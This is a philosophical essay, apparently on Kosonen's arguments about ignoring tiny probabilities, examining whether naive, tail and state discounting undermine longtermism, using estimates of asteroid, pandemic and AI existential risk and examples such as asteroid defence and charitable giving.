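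The reply that every view has problems defends tail discounting better than it defends naive discounting. By the trilemma, a theory that avoids recklessness and keeps transitivity has to be timid, so timidity alone is no reason to prefer bounded utility to a threshold. But the trilemma doesn't require a theory's advice to depend on how finely someone describes a risk, as naive discounting's does. Bounded utility and tail discounting are also timid but don't have this problem, so defenders of naive discounting can't excuse it by pointing to the problems of rival views.

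A less demanding view may also be possible. According to an online *Summary* of his paper, Tarsney distinguishes between rejecting fanaticism and rejecting its opposite, and suggests a middle position he calls *permissivism*. On this view, an agent's preferences can be incomplete, so she doesn't have to rank a tiny chance of something enormous above a sure good, or the reverse. Pascal could then keep his wallet without having to claim that paying the mugger would be worse. Accepting this view means giving up Completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

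## Whether existential risks are too improbable to count

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Some philosophers think that even a tiny reduction in such a risk can be worth more than a large benefit to people alive today, because so many people could live in the future. This is one argument for *longtermism*, the view that the expected value of our most important choices depends mainly on their effects in the far future. The argument multiplies a small probability by a vast number of lives, so it seems open to objection from anyone who favours ignoring probabilities below some threshold. They can reply that existential catastrophes are so improbable that people should make decisions as if none will happen. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, calls this reply the Low Risks Argument and rejects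 it.

The argument has to specify a period of time, because humanity will almost certainly die out eventually, and no probability threshold could exclude an event that likely. Most of the estimates Kosonen discusses cover the next hundred years.

### Estimates for a century

For asteroids, scientists can work from observations. An asteroid at least 10 km across has, on average, a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in any century. Astronomers are confident that they have found all of these asteroids in at least 99% of the sky, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 150 million that an undiscovered one will hit in the next hundred years. If a collision has a 1% chance of wiping out humanity, the risk of extinction is

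1/150,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/15,000,000,000.

Nobody can calculate the risk from engineered viruses or advanced AI in this way, because neither has ever caused an existential catastrophe, so Kosonen relies on other people's judgements. The philosopher Toby Ord gave his own estimates in a 2020 book, including a total risk of 1 in 6. For pandemics, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used several methods in 2017 and got estimates ranging from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill averaged the results of the two methods that gave the lowest risk to get 1 in 22,000. They also suggested 1 in 1,000 as a very conservative figure for AI.

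The table compares these estimates with the thresholds of Buffon (1 in 10,000), Condorcet (1 in 144,768) and Monton (about 1 in 2 quadrillion).

| Risk over the next 100 years | Estimate | Thresholds it exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from a 10 km asteroid | 1 in 15 billion | Monton's |
| Existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet (Ord) | 1 in 1,000,000 | Monton's |
| Extinction-level pandemic, lowest estimate | 1 in 600,000 | Monton's |
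| Extinction-level pandemic, Greaves and MacAskill's average | 1 in 22,000 | Monton's and Condorcet's |
| AI catastrophe, conservative estimate | 1 in 1,000 | All three |
| Extinction-level pandemic, highest estimate | 1 in 50 | All three |
| Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic (Ord) | 1 in 30 | All three |
| Existential catastrophe from AI (Ord) | 1 in 10 | All three |
| Existential catastrophe from any cause (Ord) | 1 in 6 | All three |

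Someone with Monton's threshold can't ignore any of these risks as the table describes them, while someone with Buffon's can ignore asteroids, and pandemics too on the lower estimates, but not AI. The estimates may be too high. Kosonen mentions Luisa Rodriguez, who argues that humanity would probably recover from a catastrophe that left survivors, and that it is hard to imagine one sudden event killing everyone. But Ord's total would have to be more than 1,600 times too high to fall below even Buffon's threshold.

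More recent estimates for AI are mostly higher than 1 in 1,000. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, and that a quarter of the researchers gave a probability of at least 25%.

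These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, and only about 10% of the researchers invited responded. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it drew on. Who answers can make a big difference. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the question beforehand, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

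*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the survey question. The result matches the human median, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the models learned from human writing, which includes much discussion of this risk.

Individual researchers' estimates vary widely and often refer to different things. Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within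 three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who calls any such number a wild guess and thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios also notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. A narrower outcome can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so whether a risk reaches the threshold can also depend on which outcome is chosen.

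The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to be less speculative by starting from reference classes, which are groups of comparable cases. The starting probability of extinction from AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined them. He concluded that the risk isn't a case of Pascal's mugging.

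Such deep uncertainty doesn't help the case for ignoring the risk. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a 1 in 100 chance that the median researcher is right about the 10% figure, and that otherwise there is no risk. Her own probability of catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. To get below the threshold, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the median researcher is wrong.

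### Shorter periods, smaller risks

A century is only a convenient unit, and an agent who uses naive discounting can choose another. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next century is 1 in 1,000, and the risk is constant throughout. The table shows the result when the agent counts a catastrophe in each shorter period as a separate outcome.

| Length of each period | Probability of a catastrophe in a given period | Thresholds it falls below |
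|---|---|---|
| Century | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| Year | 1 in 100,000 | Buffon's |
| Month | 1 in 1.2 million | Buffon's and Condorcet's |
| Second | 1 in 3.2 trillion | Buffon's and Condorcet's |
| Millisecond | 1 in 3.2 quadrillion | All three |

An agent who divides the century into milliseconds has about 3.2 trillion possible catastrophes to consider. Under naive discounting, she ignores every one of them, even with Monton's threshold, although the total risk is still 1 in 1,000.

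Kosonen makes the same point with asteroids. An agent could treat "extinction from an asteroid impact in the next 100 years" as one outcome, or she could distinguish an impact between 13:00 and 14:00 on 4 January 2055 from one between 14:00 and 15:00. A century has about 877,000 hours, so a risk of 1 in 15 billion per century comes to about 1 in 13 quadrillion per hour. The hourly risk is below Monton's threshold, although the risk for the whole century is more than 100,000 times the threshold.

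The choice of period can also affect which risks an agent takes seriously. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts for 2023 to 2100 into annual probabilities. The median forecast of extinction is about 1 in 7,800 per year for AI and 1 in 78,000 per year for nuclear war. If an agent accepts these forecasts, uses Buffon's threshold and thinks in years, she counts the risk from AI but ignores the risk from nuclear war. If she thinks about the whole 78 years, the risk from nuclear war is about 1 in 1,000, so she counts both. If she thinks in months, the risk from AI is about 1 in 93,000, so she ignores both.

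People don't always pay much attention to the period a risk covers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in 2023 its questions about extinction got similar answers whether or not they set a limit of a hundred years. Removing the limit can't make extinction less probable, but it could make it more probable. Apparently many researchers expect that if AI causes a catastrophe, it will do so within a century, or they may not have thought very carefully about the period.

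Combining causes has the opposite effect. Under Ord's estimates, an agent with Buffon's threshold ignores asteroids if she lists each cause separately. If she treats "an existential catastrophe this century" as a single outcome, she doesn't ignore it, because its probability is 1 in 6. Work on asteroids then has some value for her, since it slightly lowers that probability.

### What an acceptable standard can't ignore

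Kosonen concludes that naive discounting has unclear implications for existential risk, so it gives no good reason to reject longtermism. This is right if the agent may choose any partition. But once she adopts a standard level of detail, the rule has definite implications, and some standards would make the Low Risks Argument succeed. For example, individuation by preference can lead her to ignore the risk of extinction on every possible date.

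Kosonen therefore adds the constraint that the right way to distinguish outcomes, whatever it is, must not let an agent ignore a total existential risk of 1 in 6, or a 1 in 10 risk from AI. This is very plausible, since nobody thinks the same risk in Russian roulette becomes negligible if the player can't tell at which millisecond the gun will fire.

A defender of naive discounting might object that Kosonen chooses a standard by assuming the verdict it was supposed to supply. But she only uses a clear case to rule out bad standards. That is reasonable, just as one might check a new thermometer in boiling water before using it to measure unknown temperatures.

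The more serious limitation is that the constraint allows many standards. An agent could count one outcome for each cause in each century, or one outcome for all causes together. Both standards satisfy the constraint if Ord's estimates are correct, but with Buffon's threshold they lead to different decisions about asteroids. The constraint also does not apply to smaller totals. If the total existential risk were 1 in 5,000, an agent with Buffon's threshold could divide it into three equal parts and ignore them all, although the total is twice her threshold.

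A natural extension of the constraint would forbid an agent from ever ignoring a total risk above her threshold, however she divides it. The reason for objecting to the division of a 1 in 6 risk also applies to a 1 in 5,000 risk. But a defender who accepts this limit holds a view close to tail discounting.

### Extinction in the middle of the ranking

Under tail discounting, an agent ignores extinction only if it falls at one end of the ranking of outcomes from worst to best. Kosonen argues that it belongs somewhere in the middle, because the future has a reasonable chance of being better than extinction and a reasonable chance of being worse. Human and animal suffering might already make the world bad overall, and this could continue. But the world might instead be good overall, or technology might make it so.

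Suppose t is 1 in 10,000, the future has a 10% chance of being worse than extinction, and an asteroid has a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. On a strip one metre long, the worse futures take up the first ten centimetres, extinction takes up the next thousandth of a millimetre, and the better futures take up the rest. The agent cuts a tenth of a millimetre from each end. Neither cut reaches extinction, so it counts in full, even though its probability is a hundredth of her threshold.

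In general, let w be the probability of a future worse than extinction and e the probability of extinction. If better futures have a probability above t, there are three possibilities:

- If w is at least t, the whole risk of extinction counts.
- If w is less than t, but w + e is greater than t, part of the risk counts.
- If w + e is no greater than t, the agent ignores extinction completely.

The chance of a future worse than extinction matters only when extinction is very improbable. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 10, the cut at Buffon's threshold would remove only a thousandth of that risk, even if extinction were the worst possible outcome. To ignore a 1 in a million asteroid risk, an agent with Buffon's threshold would have to be at least 99.99% sure that the future won't be worse than extinction. Few people could justify so much confidence. Dividing extinction into separate outcomes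 by date doesn't help her ignore the risk either.

If people ruled out every future worse than extinction, extinction would move to the left-hand end of the strip, where the cut would remove the asteroid risk completely. Oddly, making the future safer in one respect would lead the agent to ignore a risk that hadn't changed. Pascal's chance of going to Heaven had a similar effect on his decision about the mugger.

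Kosonen considers the objection that all this counts against tail discounting, because people adopted a threshold to ignore very improbable outcomes, and extinction may be one of them. A case she takes from the philosopher Dylan Balfour shows the strength of this objection. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says that the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines, but can't pay its electricity bill without another £2. He has forgotten his wallet, he says, but Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint of the ale.

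If Pascal gives this story a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, and extinction would prevent 140 trillion future lives, buying the pint saves 0.014 lives in expectation. Distributing bednets against malaria saves a life for a little over $4,000, so saving 0.014 lives that way would cost more than $50. The pint is therefore a bargain for someone who maximises the expected number of lives. Tail discounting lets Pascal refuse a mugger who offers a fantastic reward, but it still favours buying the pint if extinction is in the middle of the ranking. The trimming removes only the ends of the ranking, so it doesn't affect the tiny amount of probability that the pint would move from extinction to survival.

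A defender can say that tail discounting still limits what such strangers can get. The gain from preventing an outcome is at most its probability multiplied by the difference in value between the two ends of the trimmed strip. Once the stranger's story is improbable enough, he can't compensate by describing an even larger future, as he could if Pascal maximised expected utility without a limit. But the limit may be very high, and if a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance can still determine what someone does, the limit isn't what most people want from a threshold.

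To avoid this, an agent could measure how much each outcome differs from a fixed baseline, such as doing nothing, and trim the largest differences. She then ignores the enormous but very improbable difference that the pint makes, and keeps her £2. Kosonen thinks this version doesn't undermine longtermism either, but her reasons concern how likely people are to make a difference rather than how likely extinction is.

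### If large futures are too improbable

Tail discounting also removes some of the best futures, which weakens the case for preventing extinction. If people settle other planets, or create *digital minds* that run on computers, the future population could be far larger than the Earth could support. These futures would be at the right-hand end of the strip. Kosonen calls the resulting objection the Small Future Argument: an agent who ignores such improbable futures can't expect enough future people for longtermism to be true.

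To test this, Kosonen asks what a donor could achieve with $10,000. A charity that distributes bednets would save about 2.5 lives with it. She divides 2.5 by the small reduction in risk that the same donation might buy, which gives the number of future lives at which both uses of the money do equally well. She then works out how long humanity would have to last to reach that number, assuming a constant population of 11 billion and an average lifespan of 80 years:

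future lives = 11 billion × years ÷ 80

| Risk to reduce | Future lives needed | How long humanity must last, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemics | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroids | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The figure for AI is longer than the formula alone would give, because Kosonen leaves out people who live in the next hundred years.

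Kosonen compares these requirements with several estimates of how long humanity might last if it stayed on Earth. The risk of extinction from natural causes suggests at least 87,000 years, or about 12 trillion people, which meets the requirement for AI but not for pandemics. Hominin species have lasted about a million years on average, which would give 140 trillion people, enough for pandemics as well. The Earth should remain habitable for around a billion years, and lasting that long would give 140,000 trillion people, more than enough for all three. She acknowledges that humans are not a typical species, and that the population may decline instead of levelling off at 11 billion.

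The case for AI doesn't depend on a very long future. Humanity can expect to last 265 years if the annual risk of extinction is no more than about 0.38%, and Ord's 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18% a year. An agent who ignores improbably long futures would still count almost all of those expected years. At an annual risk of 0.38%, humanity has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting another 2,000 years, and the years before then contribute 264 of the 265 expected years.

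The longer estimates are harder to combine with a high risk. If humanity faces a 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe in every century, it will probably not last 87,000 years, let alone a million. The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this point against arguments that use high estimates of existential risk to support longtermism. The *Simple Model*, which comes from Ord, makes the problem clear. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the risk of an existential catastrophe in each century, and suppose both stay constant. The expected value of the future is

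v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If each life counts as one unit, v is 11 billion × 100 ÷ 80, or 13.75 billion. With r at 1 in 6, the expected total is five times v, or about 69 billion lives. This is enough for AI, but it is less than a thousandth of what Kosonen requires for pandemics.

The model also limits how much anyone can gain by reducing the risk this century. Suppose people reduce it by a fraction f, from r to r − fr. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

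fr × v/r = fv.

The r cancels out, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent this century but also shortens the future by the same proportion. Even eliminating the risk this century would be worth only one extra century of human life, whether the risk was 1 in 6 or 1 in a million. That is still a great deal, but it isn't the astronomical value many longtermists have in mind.

They can avoid this limit by denying that the risk is constant. On the *time of perils* hypothesis, humanity is going through an unusually dangerous period, perhaps because of new technologies. If humanity survives this period, the risk will be much lower. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth about 137.5 trillion lives, just above the requirement for pandemics. Ord thinks humanity should aim for a lasting period of low risk. Thorstad thinks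 the time of perils hypothesis is probably false.

A threshold does little to settle this disagreement. An agent who agrees with Thorstad might still give the hypothesis a probability of 1%. With t at 1 in 10,000, tail discounting removes only a hundredth of that 1%, and the rest contributes more than a trillion expected lives, which is over fifty times the requirement for AI but only about a hundredth of the requirement for pandemics. The agent could ignore the long future completely only if she were at least 99.99% sure that the risk will never fall so low. Kosonen makes a similar point about space settlement and digital minds. She thinks it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that neither will happen, because nobody knows of a physical reason why either should be impossible.

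## Whether one person's chance of making a difference is too small

A 1 in 1,000 risk of an AI catastrophe this century is above even Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, but the chance that one person's donation prevents the catastrophe may be only 1 in 10 billion. Kosonen calls the objection to longtermism based on this difference the No Difference Argument. On this argument, an agent's chance of affecting whether an existential catastrophe happens is so small that she should ignore it, however large the risk itself is.

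Naive discounting doesn't support the argument if the agent treats an AI catastrophe as one outcome. The probability of a catastrophe is 0.001 if she does nothing and 0.0009999999 if she donates. Both probabilities are above Buffon's threshold, so she discounts neither and counts the whole reduction as a benefit of donating. Tail discounting gives nearly the same result when extinction is in the middle of the ranking of outcomes. She can ignore the reduction only if she applies the threshold to the difference her donation makes.

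### Ignoring the state in which a gift matters

*State discounting* does this by applying the threshold to states instead of outcomes. The agent sets aside every state with a probability below the threshold, rescales the remaining probabilities and compares expected utilities, using ordinary expected utility to break ties. In the version Kosonen concentrates on, the agent compares each option with a baseline of doing nothing, and this comparison determines the states.

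For the donor with $10,000 who is considering a gift to AI safety research, there are three states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | about 0.999 |
| Give to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

The gift matters only in state 2. With any threshold above 1 in 10 billion, the donor ignores that state, so the gift is no better than doing nothing, except as a tie-breaker. Bednets save two or three lives whatever happens, so she should buy bednets instead. By ordinary expected value, however, the first gift is better. Kosonen puts the number of future people at 12 trillion if humanity lasts 87,000 years. On that figure, a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving that future is worth 1,200 lives.

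The donor's threshold greatly affects how much she would have to give before her chance of making a difference counted. We can work out the amount if we assume that the reduction in risk grows in proportion to the gift.

| Risk | Reduction from $10,000 | Gift needed (Monton) | Gift needed (Condorcet) | Gift needed (Buffon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 billion | 5 cents | $690 million | $10 billion |
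| Pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | $250 | $3.5 trillion | Impossible |
| Asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | $165,000 | Impossible | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that the whole risk is below the threshold, so no gift could reduce it by as much as the threshold. The whole risk is 1 in 22,000 for pandemics, on Greaves and MacAskill's average, and 1 in 15 billion for asteroids. With Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2,000 trillion, the donor ignores only the $10,000 gift to asteroid detection. The No Difference Argument therefore rules out work on AI or pandemics only if the threshold is much higher than his. The argument may also apply only to donors, since Kosonen notes that some people who work on these risks directly might have a larger chance of making a difference.

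State discounting has a further difficulty because the reductions in the table are net figures. A gift could also cause a catastrophe, for instance by speeding up dangerous research. Suppose a gift has a 2 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and its chance of causing one is lower by 1 in 10 billion. Both chances are above Buffon's threshold, so the donor counts both, and the net reduction of 1 in 10 billion counts in full. If the gift could only help, and reduced the risk by the same amount, she would ignore the reduction, so state discounting favours the gift that might do harm.

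### How finely to divide the states

The donor's table distinguishes its three states only by whether her gift affects the occurrence of an AI catastrophe. Kosonen points out that an AI catastrophe could happen in many ways and that treating them all alike seems arbitrary. If the donor describes states finely enough, every state falls below the threshold, just as every outcome did.

The least arbitrary alternative is again to distinguish states by the value of what happens in them. But then an agent can ignore a large chance of making a difference. Suppose an official could give an order that has a 10% chance of preventing human extinction. If she distinguishes the states by the day on which extinction would otherwise come, as in the earlier example of a 10% risk spread over a century, then on either Condorcet's threshold or Buffon's she ignores every state in which her order would prevent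 extinction. The No Difference Argument wasn't meant to support this, since her chance of making a difference is 1 in 10.

Distinguishing states by value can also violate statewise dominance. In Kosonen's example, the Earth will be habitable for another billion years, and either of two space programmes might help humanity last longer. Exactly one of four events will happen, and which one happens determines how many billions of years humanity lasts.

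| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3% | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| Programme 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The programmes cost the same, so we can leave the cost out. Programme 1 is better if event 2 happens and equally good otherwise, so it dominates programme 2. Suppose the threshold is just above 2% and utility equals the number of years in billions.

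When the agent compares programme 1 with doing nothing, events 2 and 3 lead to the same result, five billion years instead of one. They form a single state with a probability of 2%, which she ignores. When she compares programme 2 with doing nothing, event 2 belongs with event 1, because both lead to two billion years. Together they have a probability of 4%, so she counts them and ignores only event 3. The values are

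Programme 1: (0.03 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.03

Programme 2: (0.04 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ÷ 0.99 ≈ 1.04

She therefore chooses the dominated programme. She counts event 2 in favour of programme 2, which does moderately well in that event, but not in favour of programme 1, which does much better.

The agent could avoid this by comparing all her options at once and using the same states for each. She would then ignore events 2 and 3 for both programmes, find that they tied, and choose programme 1 because its ordinary expected utility is higher, at 1.11 against 1.08. But the level of detail would then depend on which options she has. Kosonen shows this with another choice between charities, where the threshold is 2% and the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5%. One gift buys bednets that save two lives, and another lowers the risk to 3%. With only these two options, there is a 2% chance that the choice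 decides whether the catastrophe happens, so the donor counts it and gives to AI safety.

Then a third charity appears that lowers the risk to 4% and also saves one life. The 2% state splits into two states with a probability of 1% each. In one, either AI charity would prevent the catastrophe, and in the other, only the original one would. The donor ignores both states and buys bednets, so adding another way to reduce the risk has led her to stop trying to reduce it. If she instead compares the charities two at a time, her preferences form a cycle: she prefers the original AI charity to bednets, bednets to the new charity, and the new charity to the original one.

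### One choice or many

Under Monton's threshold, the donor counts the chance that a single payment of $10,000 to AI safety research will make a difference. If she instead makes 250,000 payments of four cents each, the chance for each payment is slightly too small to count. She can therefore change the advice by dividing her gift, without changing how she describes the world.

Yoaav Isaacs used repeated choices in 2016 as an objection to ignoring small probabilities at all. Suppose a woman can save a minute on her walk to work by crossing a railway line, with a 1 in 20,000 chance each time that a train kills her. With Buffon's threshold, she ignores the risk and crosses. If she faces the same choice every day for 55 years, or about 20,000 times, and always crosses, the chance that a train kills her at some point is

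1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

According to Kosonen, Monton and Nicholas Smith both reply that the agent should assess relevantly similar choices together. If the total probability of an event across all of them is above the threshold, she shouldn't ignore it in any of them. The woman then has to count the risk on every crossing. If she can expect to live another 30 years, each crossing shortens her life by about 13 hours on average and saves her a minute, so she goes the long way round.

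This reply gives the right advice, but it requires her to know which choices belong together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* raises the same difficulty against Greaves and MacAskill, who want to show that acting on odds of one in a million isn't fanatical, but seem willing to allow that acting on odds of one in a billion might be. The post points out that the risk of dying is roughly one in a million for a 500-mile drive and one in a billion for a one-mile drive. But a 500-mile drive is made up of one-mile drives. At one in a billion per mile, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for sixty years has a lifetime risk of about 1 in 1,700. With Buffon's threshold, she would ignore the risk from each year of driving but not the risk from all sixty years together.

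The woman at the railway also has to decide whether past crossings count. If they don't, she takes the long way for decades, until she has only two crossings left before she retires. Their combined risk is just under 1 in 10,000, so she ignores it and crosses. If past crossings do count, she should take the long way even on her last day, while a visitor who faces the same risk only once may cross.

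Kosonen notes that Smith and Monton's reply also assumes that rational agents can commit themselves to their future choices. Without this ability, an agent who assesses the series as a whole could still go wrong one step at a time. Resolute choice required the same ability in the discussion of money pumps.

Looking at a whole series of choices might even count against having a threshold. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer that people consistently choose the option with the highest expected value, once they think about the larger series each decision belongs to. To the extent that the series should guide each choice, the agent then has a reason to count small probabilities in full, rather than only when they add up to a threshold. The argument is persuasive for the railway line, where the risk is almost sure to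 matter eventually. It is less persuasive for the donor's 1 in 10 billion chance, since no donor makes enough such gifts for one of them to be likely to succeed. Any series of gifts that is likely to matter would consist mostly of other people's gifts. *On expected utility, part 1* similarly considers the long-run argument insufficient for decisions people make only once or a few times, such as choosing a career.

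### A preventable collision

Kosonen applies the objection from repeated choices to a group of people. In the example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and will almost certainly hit unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success, and each attempt requires a small sacrifice. If enough operators try, at least one will probably succeed.

Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. If every operator launches, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. But each operator's chance of making a difference is at most 1 in 20,000, below Buffon's threshold. An operator who applies state discounting therefore ignores the only state in which her launch matters, and doesn't launch, to save fuel. If all the operators do the same, the asteroid hits the Earth.

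Making the disaster worse doesn't change the advice, because the stakes don't count when the probability is below the threshold. An operator who maximises the expected number of lives saved would launch. With eight billion people on Earth, her launch saves 400,000 lives in expectation if nobody else tries. Even if all the others launch too, her chance of making the difference is about 1 in 3 million, so her launch saves about 2,700 lives in expectation.

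Derek Parfit called cases like this *Each-We Dilemmas*, in which the group does worse by a theory's standards if each person does better by them. The operators all want to save everyone and all accept the same theory, whereas people in a prisoner's dilemma do badly because each is looking after herself.

Voting is a more ordinary example. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would benefit 50 million people by an average of $100 each. Her vote is then worth $500 to the public in expectation, which is a good reason to spend half an hour at the polling station. Kosonen observes that someone who ignores very small probabilities can't use this common defence of voting.

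She also has a version for rules that ignore improbable outcomes. Many asteroids are approaching, and each has only a tiny chance of hitting the Earth, but at least one probably will. Each defence system can target only one asteroid, so each operator ignores the one assigned to her. This problem arises only if she describes a collision with her own asteroid as a separate outcome. If she treats "an asteroid hits the Earth" as one outcome, the risk is too large to ignore, and her launch slightly reduces it.

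A gap between individuals and groups can also help a defender of discounting. Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, uses one to resist Jacob Nebel's argument for Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Nebel's argument requires that a prospect which is better for each person is also better overall. That principle fails if each person may ignore a small chance of something that will almost certainly happen to somebody. The asteroid example shows how allowing such a gap can lead to a bad outcome when people decide what to do.

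### Counting everyone's chance together

Kosonen argues that someone who ignores small probabilities has to accept *Collective Difference-Making* to avoid the collision. This principle says that an agent should take other people's choices into account and consider whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. She describes two ways to apply it. The operators could choose a threshold low enough that the dilemma doesn't arise, and lower it again if it does. Or they could add up the chances across all their choices, as Smith and Monton recommend for one person's choices over time, and count the chance in full whenever the total reaches the threshold. Under the second method, the operators' combined chance is 99.3%, so each of them launches.

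Adding up chances doesn't mean everyone must pay Pascal's mugger. Suppose the mugger makes his offer to a vast number of people. Every reward depends on whether he has magical powers, so if one person's payment would bring no reward, nobody's would. The chance that at least one of them gets the promised reward is still about 1 in 10 quadrillion, so they can all ignore it. The asteroid defences are different because they succeed or fail independently. If 10 quadrillion people each met a different mugger, and each mugger's honesty was independent of the others', the total chance would be about 63%, and under the principle they shouldn't ignore it.

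Mintz-Woo (2016), in *A New Defence of Probability Discounting*, gives a reason to be careful about how we use the group's total. (By "probability discounting" he means weighting a result by its probability, not ignoring unlikely results.) He criticises the philosopher Simon Caney for judging high carbon emissions as a social practice, objecting that driving is also a practice that is almost certain to kill many people, so the same reasoning would forbid all driving. Judging the whole practice also hides the difference between practices in which each act adds almost nothing to the danger and those in which each act adds a good deal. Collective Difference-Making can avoid this fault if it uses the total only to decide whether people may ignore a risk. Once the total is above the threshold, each person weighs the good and bad effects of her own act, so a short trip to hospital can be judged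 differently from a long drive for fun.

Kosonen thinks the chance that all donors together prevent an existential catastrophe is non-negligible. Her example is $1 billion of spending on AI safety. She assumes that the risk this century is 0.1% and that the money would remove a hundredth of it:

0.001 × 0.01 = 1/100,000.

This reduction of 1 in 100,000 is above Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 but only a tenth of Buffon's. So by Kosonen's own figures, someone who uses Buffon's threshold should ignore even the combined effect of the whole $1 billion. Kosonen calls the estimate conservative. If the risk is 5%, the expert median she cites, the same spending lowers it by 1 in 2,000, well above Buffon's threshold. But the spending could also remove a smaller share of the risk than she assumes. If $1 billion removes only a thousandth of a 0.1% risk, the reduction is 1 in a million, below both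 thresholds.

A billion dollars is also an arbitrary amount. If the effect is proportional to the money, $500 million lowers the risk by only 1 in 200,000, which is too small to count under Condorcet's threshold, while $10 billion lowers it by 1 in 10,000, which is just enough to meet Buffon's. Deciding how much spending to count as one effort means choosing a level of detail, and a donor who wants to buy bednets will choose differently from one who wants to fund AI safety research.

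The whole risk from asteroids is below both of these thresholds, so no group's chance of preventing an impact can reach either one. Kosonen accepts that there may be some existential risks that people can't affect enough even together, and that ignoring small probabilities could therefore influence which risks longtermists work on. With Monton's threshold, the donor can count her gifts to AI and pandemics without appealing to a group. Collective assessment matters most for people whose thresholds are between the individual's chance and the group's.

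### Why the group's chance might matter to a donor

A donor controls only her own money, so she needs a reason to care about a probability that depends on what everyone else does. Kosonen discusses several such reasons.

Some philosophers, including Alexander Dietz, think groups can have reasons for action, as individuals do. A group could then have a duty to stop the asteroid even if its members have never coordinated and never will. This helps only if the group's reason gives each member a reason to do her part. That is the controversial step, because an operator who is sure that nobody else will launch can't do much to carry out the group's duty.

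Julia Nefsky argues that a person can *help* bring something about even if the result won't depend on her act. For example, a vote for the better candidate helps elect him if the result depends partly on how many people vote for him, and nobody yet knows whether enough people will do so or whether he will win. Donations to reduce existential risk seem to fit these conditions. But Kosonen doubts that Nefsky would extend the idea to the asteroid. Nefsky's theory is about acts whose effects depend on enough people acting together, whereas each defence system has its own small chance of working regardless of what the others do.

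According to *rule consequentialism*, people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, which avoids the question of what each act contributes. A rule of launching at dangerous asteroids would save the Earth and a rule of saving fuel would not, so each operator should launch. A rule of supporting work on existential risks could be justified in the same way.

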